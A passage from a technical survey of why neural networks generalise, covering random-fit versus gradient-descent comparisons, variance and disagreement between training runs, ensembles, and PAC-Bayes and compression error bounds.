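| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST, but with pictures of clothing. Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the gap shrinks as data are added. On MNIST, full-batch descent's lead falls from 30 points to 13.5. They use this trend to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and others, who used much more data and found that typical networks that fit the training data often predicted at least as well as those trained by gradient descent.

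The trend is less clear when the methods are compared by the ratio of their errors. On MNIST, the typical random fit makes 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The gap in percentage points shrinks because both methods improve, but the relative advantage of gradient descent grows. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4, partly because gradient descent gained nothing from the second 300 images. These experiments don't show whether the gap would close with thousands of images.

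Zhao's accept-or-reject networks averaged about 90% with 600 MNIST images, close to full-batch gradient descent in this table and far above the typical random fit. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ and Zhao's weights are not restricted to two values. Still, the derivation of the sign rule would lead us to expect this result, which suggests that Zhao's search does much more than randomly pick a network that fits the training data.

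Random guessing works on very large networks if it starts near weights that are already good. *Iterative RandOpt* makes many versions of a trained language model by adding random noise to its weights, keeps the versions that score best on a task, and takes a majority vote among them. It then trains a single model to imitate the vote and repeats the process. With OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, this reached 92.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ahead of standard reinforcement-learning methods given the same amount of computation. The starting weights came from long training by gradient descent, so the result applies only to weights near those of a trained network.

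### Why a random fitting network can predict well

In 2024 Buzaglo and others proved that guess-and-check predicts well if a much smaller network, called the teacher, could have produced the labels. Madhow and Wang recount and extend the argument in *Deep lifts* (2026). In outline, it has two steps.

Let p be the share of all weight settings that compute the same function as the teacher. If the labels contain no mistakes, all of these settings fit the training data. Now consider a setting whose true risk is above r. It fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − r)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−rn). Averaged over training sets, bad settings that happen to fit therefore make up less than exp(−rn) of all settings, while good ones make up at least p. A randomly chosen fitting network is bad with probability at most exp(−rn)/p. Setting this equal to η gives, with probability at least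 1 − η,

true risk ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/η)) / n

This closely resembles the bound that weights functions by prior probability, with p as the prior probability of the teacher's function. Drawing weights at random already defines a prior, so nobody has to choose one to suit the problem.

The second step gives a lower bound on p. Suppose the network has D layers of W neurons, the teacher has w neurons per layer, and each weight takes one of q values, including zero. A copy of the teacher can occupy w neurons in every layer. The wW weights entering those neurons must have particular values, either the teacher's weights or zeros that shut out the other neurons. The weights entering the other neurons can have any value because they don't affect the copy's output. So p is at least (1/q)^(wWD), and ln(1/p) is at most wWD·ln q. Without a teacher, counting all the weights gives W²D·ln q. With a teacher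 of width 10 inside a network of width 1,000, the theorem requires a hundredth as many examples.

The theorem still requires many examples. For three layers and three possible values per weight, wWD·ln q is about 33,000, and a guarantee of 10% error takes about 330,000 examples. The number required grows in proportion to W. The theorem can explain why a wide network need not be much worse than its size suggests, but not why it would be better than a narrower one.

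Madhow and Wang allowed continuous weights instead of a finite set of values. Exact copies of the teacher then have zero volume, so Madhow and Wang use the volume of weight settings close to a copy, which compute nearly the same function. Small errors can grow from layer to layer, so the settings must be closer to a copy when the teacher is deeper, which adds a factor of the teacher's depth d to the bound. If a network is drawn uniformly from all those with weights between −M and M that fit every training output to within a tolerance τ, its probability of missing a new output by more than τ is at most wdWD/n, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

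Those factors are large in their full formula. For a teacher with two layers of 10 neurons, a network with three layers of 1,000, inputs of 784 numbers between −1 and 1, M = 1 and τ = 0.1, the numerator is about 1.8 million times a constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. The bound is therefore vacuous for every data set discussed so far. For some families of smooth functions, however, the error falls with n at the best rate any method can achieve, up to logarithms.

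The theorem also covers wrong labels, with a bound of about W(wD + m)d/n if an adversary corrupts m of the n outputs. The proof enlarges the teacher slightly to add a narrow spike at each corrupted point, so that it fits all the data and is still correct almost everywhere else. With a fixed fraction of wrong labels, the bound tends to about W times that fraction, so 1% of wrong labels makes it vacuous for any network wider than about 100 neurons. This guarantee is much weaker than the benign overfitting of some linear models, where the harm from noise disappears as the data grow.

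### Matrix factorisation and the effect of width and depth

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that guess-and-check can fail where gradient descent succeeds. The task is to recover a hidden matrix (a table of numbers) from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The matrix has low rank, meaning its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. The learner's answer is a product of d matrices of width k, which is equivalent to a linear network of depth d.

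Suppose a two-by-two table has first row (1, 2) and second row (2, ?). If the table has rank one, its second row is a multiple of its first, so the missing number must be 4. If all four entries are independent random numbers, the three known entries give no information about the fourth.

A product of two very wide random matrices behaves like the second case. Each entry is a sum of many independent terms, and as k grows the entries approach independent Gaussian numbers. Alexander and colleagues prove that in this limit, weights that fit the data predict no better than weights drawn without using the data, and that for Gaussian weights the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The theorem also covers activations such as tanh and sine, where flipping the input's sign flips the output's sign. An earlier theorem guarantees that, for two layers without activations and suitable measurements,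 gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the matrix at any width.

A product of many random matrices behaves like the first case because it is close to rank one. If the hidden matrix also has rank one, most settings that fit the measurements recover it, and the chance of failure shrinks in proportion to 1/d. This result assumes a linear network, suitable measurements and rescaled weights.

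In the experiments, the hidden matrix had 25 entries and the learner had 15 measurements. Guess-and-check got worse with width until it was no better than chance, and improved with depth towards the level of gradient descent, which did well throughout. The width theorem fixes in advance how closely the network must fit the measurements, so a much stricter tolerance might still make guess-and-check work at any given width.

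Results on the size of guessed networks now point in several directions.

| Study | Networks and data | Guess-and-check with more width | Guess-and-check with more depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Convolutional, 2 to 32 images | Better at equal rescaled loss | Not a focus |
| Peleg and Hein | Three architectures, up to 32 images | About the same | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Two-valued weights, 30 to 600 images | Better in five of six comparisons, by 1 to 2 points | Better in three of six |
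| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation, 15 measurements | Worse, down to chance | Better |

The theorems are compatible. A rank-one matrix is a very narrow teacher, so the argument of Buzaglo and others would apply to a similar problem, but its guarantee weakens as W grows and becomes vacuous when W goes to infinity with n fixed. The theorem of Alexander and colleagues covers that limit. It does not cover rectified linear units or Zhao's Gaussian neurons, for which flipping the sign of the input does not flip the sign of the output, and this may be why the image experiments show no such collapse.

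The disagreement over depth probably has more to do with the target function. Depth pushes random matrix products towards low rank, which helps because the hidden matrix has low rank. No theorem shows that deep random image networks compute functions closer to the true labelling of digits than shallow ones do. In general, a random network that fits the training data predicts well to the extent that the functions its architecture usually produces resemble the target function.

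### Architectures that favour simple functions

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined what kinds of function untrained networks with random weights usually produce. They evaluated each network on a regular grid of points, which gives a grey-scale picture when the network has two inputs, and measured the complexity of the output in three ways: the average frequency of the waves that add up to it, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well a standard compression program could shrink it. The three measures agreed closely.

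Networks of rectified linear units almost always computed simple, slowly varying functions, at every depth and weight size tested. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations did so only when their weights were small, and their functions became much more complex as weight size and depth increased. Width made no difference. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept functions simple, and layer normalisation removed the influence of weight size. Multiplying signals together inside the network made the functions more complex.

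Teney and colleagues also built a network without a bias toward simple functions. Its random weights give every frequency equal strength, so its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found it practically useless for prediction. So gradient descent alone did not make the trained network simple. In ordinary architectures, a network's complexity with random weights correlated strongly with its complexity after training.

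A preference for simple functions helps only when the target function is simple. On tasks such as modular arithmetic, architectures that start from more complex functions can generalise better. Teney and colleagues also point out that researchers have settled on architectures that work on real data, so the preference for simple functions may partly result from decades of such selection.

Limits on the weights hardly change the complexity of a typical random function in a network of rectified linear units, but they largely determine it in a Gaussian network. Lowering the limit on the stretching coefficients therefore restricted Zhao's search to slowly varying functions before any data were used. Choosing the control parameters, whether by design risk or by test accuracy, thus amounts to choosing the complexity of the typical function.

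Peleg and Hein argue that depth does harm because deeper random networks compute more complex functions, but Teney and colleagues find that depth hardly affects the complexity of rectified-linear networks. The two groups used different architectures and inputs. Peleg and Hein also judged complexity indirectly, by how rarely a random network fits the data. Fits can become rarer for other reasons, for instance if deep random networks often give every image the same label.

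### Whether the noise in gradient descent is needed

One popular explanation of good generalisation is that the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each slope from a few examples, drives training away from poor solutions. Most of the comparisons with guess-and-check cannot test this explanation because their gradient method was noisy. Peleg and Hein, for example, trained on two images at a time, so their results show an advantage for the whole method but do not separate the effect of the noise from that of the descent.

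The experiments of Pakman and colleagues separate the effect of mini-batch noise from that of gradient descent itself. Across three networks, two data sets and three training-set sizes, full-batch descent predicted better than mini-batch descent in 16 of 18 comparisons, and mini-batch descent's advantage in the other two was small. Removing the noise therefore did not eliminate descent's lead over randomly chosen networks that fit the training data, and usually widened it. The networks were small and their weights could take only two values. Both methods also used the same learning rate, so mini-batch descent might have done better with more tuning.

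Results for larger networks are similar. Pakman and colleagues report that Geiping and others trained image networks in 2022 with full-batch gradient descent and matched the accuracy of the stochastic version, but added explicit regularisation, a penalty built into the training. Noise in ordinary training may thus have some of the same benefits as a deliberate penalty.

Zhao's 2026 deep-network experiments mostly used all 60,000 digits for every trial, so they had no noise from sampling examples, but their proposals were still random. In the all-parameter search at zero temperature, Whitelam and colleagues' formula gives this random motion the same strength in every direction, whatever the data, and its effect shrinks as the steps get smaller. The noise of stochastic gradient descent comes from differences between training examples and varies with the weights. Whitelam and colleagues reached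 similar accuracy with their full-batch random search and with full-batch gradient descent, which has neither kind of noise.

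## Measurements of the difference between networks trained on the same data

Researchers can measure design risk by training the same network several times on the same data. Many have done so without using Zhao's term, usually to find out why wide networks predict well. They trained their networks by gradient descent instead of accept-or-reject search. For classifiers, Zhao recorded only the spread in test accuracy, whereas these studies also compared the runs' outputs or predicted labels.

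### Random starts and training samples

Two networks can make different predictions because they started from different random weights or because they learned from different examples. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, separated the two effects. Write f(x) for the prediction, S for the training set and O for the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Then

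Var(f(x)) = E_S[Var_O(f(x) | S)] + Var_S(E_O[f(x) | S])

The first term is the squared design risk at x, averaged over training sets. The second is the variance of the average machine from one training set to another.

Suppose that two runs on one training set return 1.0 and 1.2, and two runs on another return 1.4 and 1.6. The variance within each pair is 0.01. The pair averages, 1.1 and 1.5, have a variance of 0.04, so the total variance is 0.05. Someone with only the first training set would measure a design risk of 0.1 and miss four-fifths of the total variance.

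Neal and colleagues trained 100 networks at each width, using ten random starts on each of ten training sets resampled from the original data. The networks had one hidden layer and no weight decay, and training generally continued long after they had fitted every example. On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the variance from random starts fell with width once the networks were over-parameterised, while the variance from the training sample rose slowly and then levelled off. Total variance and bias both fell.

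The total variance also fell with width on MNIST, even with only 100 training images, and with two other gradient methods. This contradicts Geman and colleagues, who expected variance to rise with the number of hidden neurons. Neal and colleagues point out that Geman and colleagues' own network experiments had not supported that expectation either. Adding depth instead of width gave a different trend.

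In wide networks, then, most of the remaining variance comes from the training sample, which Zhao's design risk leaves out.

### How the spread shrinks with size

In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) worked out how fast the spread between runs should fall as networks grow. When gradient descent corrects the output on one training example, it also changes the outputs on other inputs. In a wide network, this side effect is a sum of contributions from all the neurons, so with h neurons in each layer, its variation between random initialisations shrinks as 1/√h. The trained function varies by a similar amount. Since the number of parameters N in a deep network grows as h², the spread between runs shrinks as N^(−1/4).

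A random change in the output slightly moves the boundary between two classes. The first-order effects of moves in opposite directions cancel on average, leaving an increase in classification error proportional to the square of the move. The excess error due to the spread should therefore shrink as N^(−1/2). Sixteen times as many parameters should halve the spread and cut the excess error to a quarter.

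They tested this on 10,000 MNIST images, with the task of telling odd digits from even ones, and trained 20 networks at each size. Beyond the size that just fits the data, the average test error followed

0.054 + 6.4·N^(−1/2) − 49·N^(−3/4)

This gives 6.6% for 100,000 parameters and 5.9% for a million, approaching a limit of 5.4%. When Geiger and colleagues fitted the exponent instead of fixing it, the gap between a single network and the average of many shrank as N^(−0.42), fairly close to the prediction.

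Averaging the outputs of the 20 networks at each size made the test error nearly flat across sizes. Almost all the benefit of extra parameters had come from the smaller spread between networks. This is good evidence for design-risk minimisation (DRM), because the average machine was about equally good at every width, and even slightly better just past the threshold than at much larger widths.

For convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging several networks improved accuracy more than widening a single one. Individual networks with 40 to 64 channels per layer, a little above the threshold, had a mean accuracy of 67% to 72%. Averaging 20 of them gave about 80.6%, while the best single networks, with 1,280 channels, reached about 77.5%. The number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the number of channels, so 20 networks with 64 channels together have about a twentieth as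 many parameters as one with 1,280. Averaging stops working close to the threshold, where test error peaks because the outputs become extremely large.

The argument for N^(−1/4) assumes the "lazy" regime, in which training barely changes the features. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019), Geiger, Spigler and colleagues tested whether the result also holds when networks learn features. They moved networks from one regime to the other by multiplying the output by a constant, which they varied over 11 orders of magnitude. On Fashion-MNIST, the variance between runs fell as 1/h in both regimes, and averaging networks of moderate width again gave the same improvement as extra width. This matters for Zhao's 2017 networks because they learn only through their features.

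### Equal accuracy and different answers

Training runs can have almost the same accuracy and still give different answers. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) notes that Picard had found random seeds whose CIFAR-10 accuracies differed by 1.3 percentage points. It argues that such differences are mostly specific to the test set. Across repeated runs, errors on different test images behave roughly as if independent, and accuracy on the full distribution of images varies little.

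Suppose every run gets 80% of 10,000 test images right and chooses at random between the right label and one wrong label on the rest. The average accuracy is then 90%. If the choices are independent, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.25), or about 22 (0.22 percentage points). Zhao measured a spread of about 0.2 points for the digit networks with 1,000 hidden neurons and 0.1 for those with 3,000.

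Two runs in this example choose different labels for 10% of the images. With a test set 100 times as large, the spread in accuracy would fall to 0.02 points, but the runs would still disagree on 10%. Zhao's design risk for classifiers may therefore depend largely on the size of the test set. The rate of disagreement between two runs is a more useful measure, and it needs no labelled test images.

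### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

Two networks that each misclassify a fraction e of new images can disagree on any fraction of them from 0 to 2e. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) reported that networks trained on separate samples disagreed on a fraction close to e. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that this nearly holds when both networks train on the same data and only the random starting weights or the order of the examples differs.

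Their explanation is calibration. In a group of many trained networks, each network votes for a label on each image. The group is calibrated if, among the images for which a fraction q of the networks vote for a label, that label is correct for a fraction q.

Suppose that for each of 100 images, 80% of the networks vote "cat" and 20% vote "dog". If the group is calibrated, 80 of the images show cats and 20 show dogs.

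- Two randomly chosen networks disagree if one votes "cat" and the other "dog", which has probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%.
- A randomly chosen network is wrong on 20% of the 80 cats and on 80% of the 20 dogs. That makes 16 + 16 expected mistakes, or 32%.

With any other vote share q, the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 2q(1 − q), so they are equal over the whole data set too. Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to any number of labels. Without calibration the equality fails. If 80% of the networks voted "cat" on each of the 100 images and all the images showed cats, the networks would still disagree 32% of the time but would be wrong 20% of the time. If all the images showed dogs, the error would be 80%.

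The table gives averages over 100 ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The last column is the group's calibration error, which by another of their theorems is an upper limit on the gap between disagreement and test error.

| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and random start | 33.6% | 34.8% | 4.4 points |
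| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 4.9 points |
| Random start only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 9.8 points |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 10.1 points |

Design risk corresponds to the third row. Runs on the same data share some mistakes, so their disagreement understates the error, here by 3 points. In the other settings that Jiang and colleagues tried, test error was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement, even with only 2,000 training images and an error above 50%. They could not fully explain why the estimate also works with a single pair of networks, since a group of two is badly calibrated.

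These experiments come close to a direct test of DRM. The settings differed in width, depth, batch size and similar choices, and almost all the networks fitted their training data, as Zhao requires. The rank correlation between disagreement and test error was generally above 0.85. It fell to about 0.6 when the comparison included only settings that used altered copies of the images, or only settings that did not. At a rank correlation of 0.6, if two settings are chosen at random, the one with less disagreement has the lower error about 80% of the time. Choosing by disagreement would usually have led to a good setting, without labelled test data.

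The error identity explains why this works. If each label is written as a list with a 1 in the position of the chosen class and 0 elsewhere, a wrong answer has a squared error of 2. The mean squared error is then twice the test error, and the squared spread equals the disagreement rate. If disagreement equals test error, the spread is half of the squared error and the average machine's squared distance from the truth is the other half. In calibrated groups the two parts therefore rise and fall together, as DRM requires.

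### When calibration fails

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking calibration requires labelled examples from the same source as the new cases, and those examples could be used to measure the test error directly. They also show that the theorem follows almost immediately from the definition of calibration and holds for a single network that outputs probabilities. In their reading, the disagreement rate is the model's own estimate of its error.

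To test whether calibration can be assumed, they trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken photographs of the same kinds of objects from ImageNet. Calibration grew worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and was worse on CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10. The estimate of test error is therefore least reliable on the images where a warning would be most useful. However, test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two levelled off. Calibration error does not explain this regularity, so the method may work better in practice than its theory guarantees.

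Jiang and colleagues accepted the point about circularity after seeing a draft of the objection, and added it to the final version of their paper. They reply that calibration seems safe to assume when new cases come from the same source as the training data. Their tests on other sources gave mixed results. They trained each network on photographs, art, cartoons or sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and tested it on all four. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched test error except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

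*On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (Jiang, Baek and Kolter, 2023) later derived accuracy and agreement from a model of which features each network happens to learn. The model explains why the two are often equal, and the paper uses it to construct natural data distributions for which they differ.

### Joint machines and single larger networks

Zhao's joint machine is itself a large network. The average of 500 networks, each with 3,000 hidden neurons and output weights of +1 or −1, equals one network with 1.5 million hidden neurons and output weights of ±1/500. The joint machine differs from a single network of the same total size only in that its parts were trained separately.

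For networks with random, fixed features, this difference almost disappears. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied minimum-norm fits with more features than examples. Such a network's prediction equals that of an infinitely wide network plus a random term that depends on which features it drew. They prove that this term averages to zero. An infinite ensemble of these networks is therefore the same function as one infinitely wide network, and a finite ensemble comes close to a single network with the same total number of features. With fewer features than examples, the proof does not apply, and averaging has an effect similar to a penalty on the weights.

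The spread between the runs is then the typical distance from one run to the infinitely wide network, whether or not that network is right. A small design risk means only that making the network wider would change little.

Networks trained on the same data behave similarly. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that the images on which an ensemble's members disagreed were largely the ones on which a single larger network improved. The larger network could also match the ensemble's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, proved for random-feature models that splitting a fixed number of features among several networks cannot beat one large network if both use the best penalty on the weights, although over-parameterised ensembles perform nearly as well.

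Splitting a wide network into an ensemble of narrower ones can worsen performance when networks learn their features. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) confirms that the variance between runs falls in inverse proportion to width and that averaging removes it. On hard tasks such as ImageNet and language modelling, however, an ensemble of narrow networks did worse than one wide network, because the narrow networks shared an error that averaging cannot remove. The CIFAR-10 ensembles of Geiger and colleagues did better than the widest single networks, so neither choice is always better. The practical advantage of Zhao's joint machines is that their members can train separately, on different computers.

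Extra width also makes disagreement harder to use as a warning. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) found that disagreement collapses as networks grow, and suggests that a large network acts like an ensemble of smaller ones inside it. Kirsch recovered some of the disagreement by extracting varied smaller networks from a single large one.

### Language models

Language models trained from different starts are fairly consistent. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports that performance and internal structure were largely stable, with some exceptions, across ten training runs at each of five model sizes. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that such models assign to the next token (a word or part of a word). At first the models agree because their predictions are all close to uniform.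 They become more alike, diverge sharply, and then slowly reconverge, though the smaller ones never do. Larger models reconverge faster. Zhao's fitting requirement would exclude the early agreement, since the models have learned almost nothing at that stage.

Much of the difference between runs arises early. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny changes to a network in the first phase of training reliably send it to a different solution, and that this sensitivity fades quickly. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much runs disagree when they share their early training and then continue separately. By their fitted formula, models that split halfway through training disagree about 63% less than fully independent runs. Measuring design risk therefore requires runs that are separate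 from the start.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured how disagreement between networks changes with size, using public language models and small models of their own. They measured disagreement by how much averaging the networks' predictions lowers the loss, which for similar predictions is proportional to the squared difference between them. This reduction in loss shrank as N^(−0.08) to N^(−0.20), depending on the family of models, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N therefore shrinks it by only 5% to 13%, compared with 29% under the N^(−1/2) law that Geiger and colleagues found for small image networks.

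Disagreement is again only part of the error. In one family of models that differed only in their random seeds, a tenfold increase in size cut the disagreement by about 31% and the remaining error of the average model by about 42%. Disagreement therefore becomes a larger share of the total as models grow, although how large depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried training the models to disagree more, but this made them less accurate, which largely cancelled the extra benefit of averaging them.

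Most of their ensembles still had a higher loss than one larger model with the same number of parameters or the same amount of training computation, though the gap narrowed with size. Ensembles can have a lower loss than a larger model when the models train repeatedly on a limited amount of text. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models on 10 to 100 million tokens and found that the loss on new text was lowest after 9 to 14 passes and then rose. Averaging the outputs of four models reduced the rise. With the same amount of training computation, the four together had a loss 0.16 lower than one model twice as wide, so they gave the correct next token about 17% more probability, as a geometric average.

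For a simpler model with random features, Yang and colleagues calculate the expected loss of E averaged members as

shared error + (variance between members)/E

With as many parameters as examples and no noise in the training outputs, the shared error stays bounded during long training while the variance keeps growing. This kind of overfitting appears as disagreement between runs, which DRM would detect. Similarly, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that weight decay about 30 times stronger than usual kept larger models improving on a fixed amount of text, and that ensembles of separately trained models could reach a still lower loss. A single model trained to imitate the ensemble kept 83% of the benefit at an eighth of the size.

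Comparing repeated runs does not reveal errors that the runs share, so detecting these requires a different comparison. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measure how improbable one language model's answer is under a different model. They propose this mainly for detecting wrong answers to which the first model gave high probability.

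## Error guarantees computed for trained networks, including language models

Training runs that agree may all be wrong in the same way, so their agreement sets no upper limit on the true risk. Capacity bounds do set one, but for decades it was vacuous for networks of practical size. Since 2017, researchers have computed useful limits by basing the penalty on how much information training put into a network's weights, rather than on the number of functions the network could compute.

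### Guarantees for a cloud of networks

In McAllester's theorem for randomly drawn networks, the penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far the distribution Q of the networks has moved from the prior P. Bounds of this type are called PAC-Bayes bounds. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed them for networks with up to 2.4 million parameters, trained on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9.

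1. Draw random starting weights w₀. The prior P is a Gaussian cloud centred on them, with the same variance λ for every weight.
2. Train the network by stochastic gradient descent until it fits the images almost perfectly.
3. Replace each trained weight w by a Gaussian centred on w with its own variance s. These Gaussians together form Q.
4. Adjust the centres, the variances and λ by gradient descent to make the sum of training error and penalty as small as possible.
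5. Calculate the bound for the resulting cloud.

Each weight adds this amount to the divergence:

½ · [s/λ + (w − w₀)²/λ − 1 + ln(λ/s)]

A weight adds nothing to the penalty if it stays centred on its starting value and can vary as widely as the prior allows. It adds 2.3 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) if it has moved by one prior standard deviation and can vary only a tenth as widely. The penalty is therefore small if most weights can vary freely without spoiling the fit.

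For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 0.016 bits per parameter. The cloud misclassified 2.8% of the training images. To turn these numbers into a guarantee, Dziugaite and Roy used a sharper version of the theorem. If q is the training error and p the true risk of the cloud, then with high probability

q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/η)) / (n − 1)

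The right-hand side is about 0.094, and the largest p that satisfies the inequality is 16.1%. The familiar square-root form would have given about 24.5%, because it doesn't account for small error rates varying less. The cloud's measured test error was 3.4%.

The bound grew slowly with size, reaching 22.3% for the network with 2.4 million parameters. When the labels were random, the divergence rose to about 201,000 nats and the bound was 135%, which is vacuous. So this penalty differs between real and random labels, which is impossible for a bound calculated from the architecture alone.

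The guarantee covers the cloud of networks, not the single network that gradient descent found. The guaranteed error is also about five times the measured error, so it shows that the networks in the cloud learned something general but does not explain how well they perform.

In principle the theorem also applies to Zhao's repeated runs. The 500 machines trained at one setting are draws from some distribution Q, and the uniform distribution over the allowed weight ranges is a natural prior. But nobody can estimate the divergence between Q and this prior from 500 points in 2.4 million dimensions. The spread between the machines' outputs is easy to measure but does not determine the divergence.

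### Guarantees from compression

A network with a short description has a high prior probability under the description-length prior, so compressing a trained network can give an error bound for the compressed version. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) compressed networks by ordinary pruning and rounding, and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds at the scale of ImageNet. The error bounds were 46% for MNIST and 96.5% for ImageNet, and the paper calls them far from tight.

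In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compressed networks much further by changing the training method.

1. Pick random starting weights θ₀ and a fixed random matrix P with d columns, where d is far smaller than the number of weights.
2. Train only d numbers w, and set the network's weights to θ₀ + Pw. A short program with a random seed can regenerate θ₀ and P, so they cost almost nothing to describe.
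3. Round each entry of w to one of L values, and learn those values during training.
4. Encode the rounded entries with a code that uses fewer bits for common values.
5. Put the total length into the bound, and repeat for other d and L to find the best trade-off.

The description is at most d·H + L·(16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits long, up to rounding, where d is the number of entries, L is the number of possible values, and H is the average number of bits per entry under the code. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 entries with seven possible values and H = 2 take about 2,200 bits. A network that needs more directions to fit its data has a longer description.

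For MNIST, the best network compressed to 0.38 kilobytes, down from 6.23 in the 2018 work, and the error bound fell to 11.6%. The bound was 58.2% for CIFAR-10 and about 94% for ImageNet. The best ImageNet network took 46 kilobytes, which gives a square-root penalty of roughly 32 percentage points, so most of the 94% comes from the compressed network's mistakes on its training images.

Even where the bounds are loose, they vary with the data as expected. A convolutional network had a shorter description than a fully connected one of the same size on CIFAR-10, but not when the pixels were shuffled. With shuffled labels, every bound was 100%. Lotfi and colleagues also found almost the same bounds for stochastic and full-batch gradient descent: 11.55% and 11.20% on MNIST, and 74.7% and 75.3% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This agrees with the evidence that the noise in stochastic gradient descent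 is unnecessary.

The method has two weaknesses as an explanation of why large networks need not overfit. The guarantee applies only to the compressed network, which is usually less accurate than the original. The bounds are also better for models with fewer parameters, although larger models usually predict better in practice.

### A pruned network worked through

After pruning, one of Zhao's networks had about 1,097 of its 334,336 weights left and still classified more than 95.5% of the test digits correctly. The prior-weighted bound gives an error guarantee for this network using only the 60,000 training images.

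Suppose that 8 bits are enough for each surviving value. This is an assumption, because Zhao stored the weights at higher precision and rounding might cost some accuracy. Each weight also needs its position among 334,336, which takes 19 bits. The total is 1,097 × 27, or about 29,600 bits. With a failure probability of 0.05 and a small correction for marking the end of the description, the added term is

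√((29,600 × 0.693 + 24) / 120,000) ≈ 0.41

or 41 percentage points. Without pruning, positions are unnecessary, but 334,336 values at 8 bits take 2.7 million bits. The added term is then 3.9, or 390 points, and the bound is vacuous.

The order in which the weights are listed doesn't matter, so a shorter code that ignores it tightens the guarantee. Recording the positions of the 1,097 remaining weights then takes about 10 bits per weight instead of 19, which reduces the total to about 19,400 bits and the added term to 34 percentage points. If the pruned network misclassifies 4% of its training images, a guess based on its test accuracy, the sharper inequality used for the PAC-Bayes bounds gives a true risk of at most about 30%. Including all 778 biases at 8 bits each would raise this bound by a few percentage points.

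The guaranteed error bound is several times the measured error of less than 4.5%, but it holds whatever search method produced the network. It does not extend to Zhao's most accurate networks, which had more than a million weights and no known short description.

### Tighter bounds that use held-out data

The tightest bounds in this field come from training a network on part of the data, centring the prior on that network, and computing the bound on the rest. Lotfi and colleagues used this method to lower their bounds to 1.4% for MNIST, 16.6% for CIFAR-10 and 40.9% for ImageNet. They warn against reading much into these numbers. If the final network hardly differs from the one at the centre of the prior, the penalty is close to zero, and the bound amounts to an ordinary test on held-out examples with a margin for sampling error, which can show that the network predicts well but not why.

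*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) gives error guarantees for published ImageNet networks without modifying them. The error bound was 57.9% for a ResNet-18 with a test error of 30.2%, and 43.1% for a Swin Transformer with a test error of 16.4%. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) instead trains a second network whose error is easier to bound, and measures how often the two networks disagree.

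Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, obtained the lowest bounds so far for ordinary networks trained from scratch. They split the training data into five parts and trained one network on each set of four. Their limit on the error of the network trained on all the data is the sum of three error rates, each with an allowance for sampling error:

- how often a nearest-neighbour classifier, working on the activations in the four-fifths network's last hidden layer, mislabels the held-out fifth;
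- how often that classifier disagrees with the four-fifths network itself;
- how often the four-fifths network disagrees with the full network on unlabelled images.

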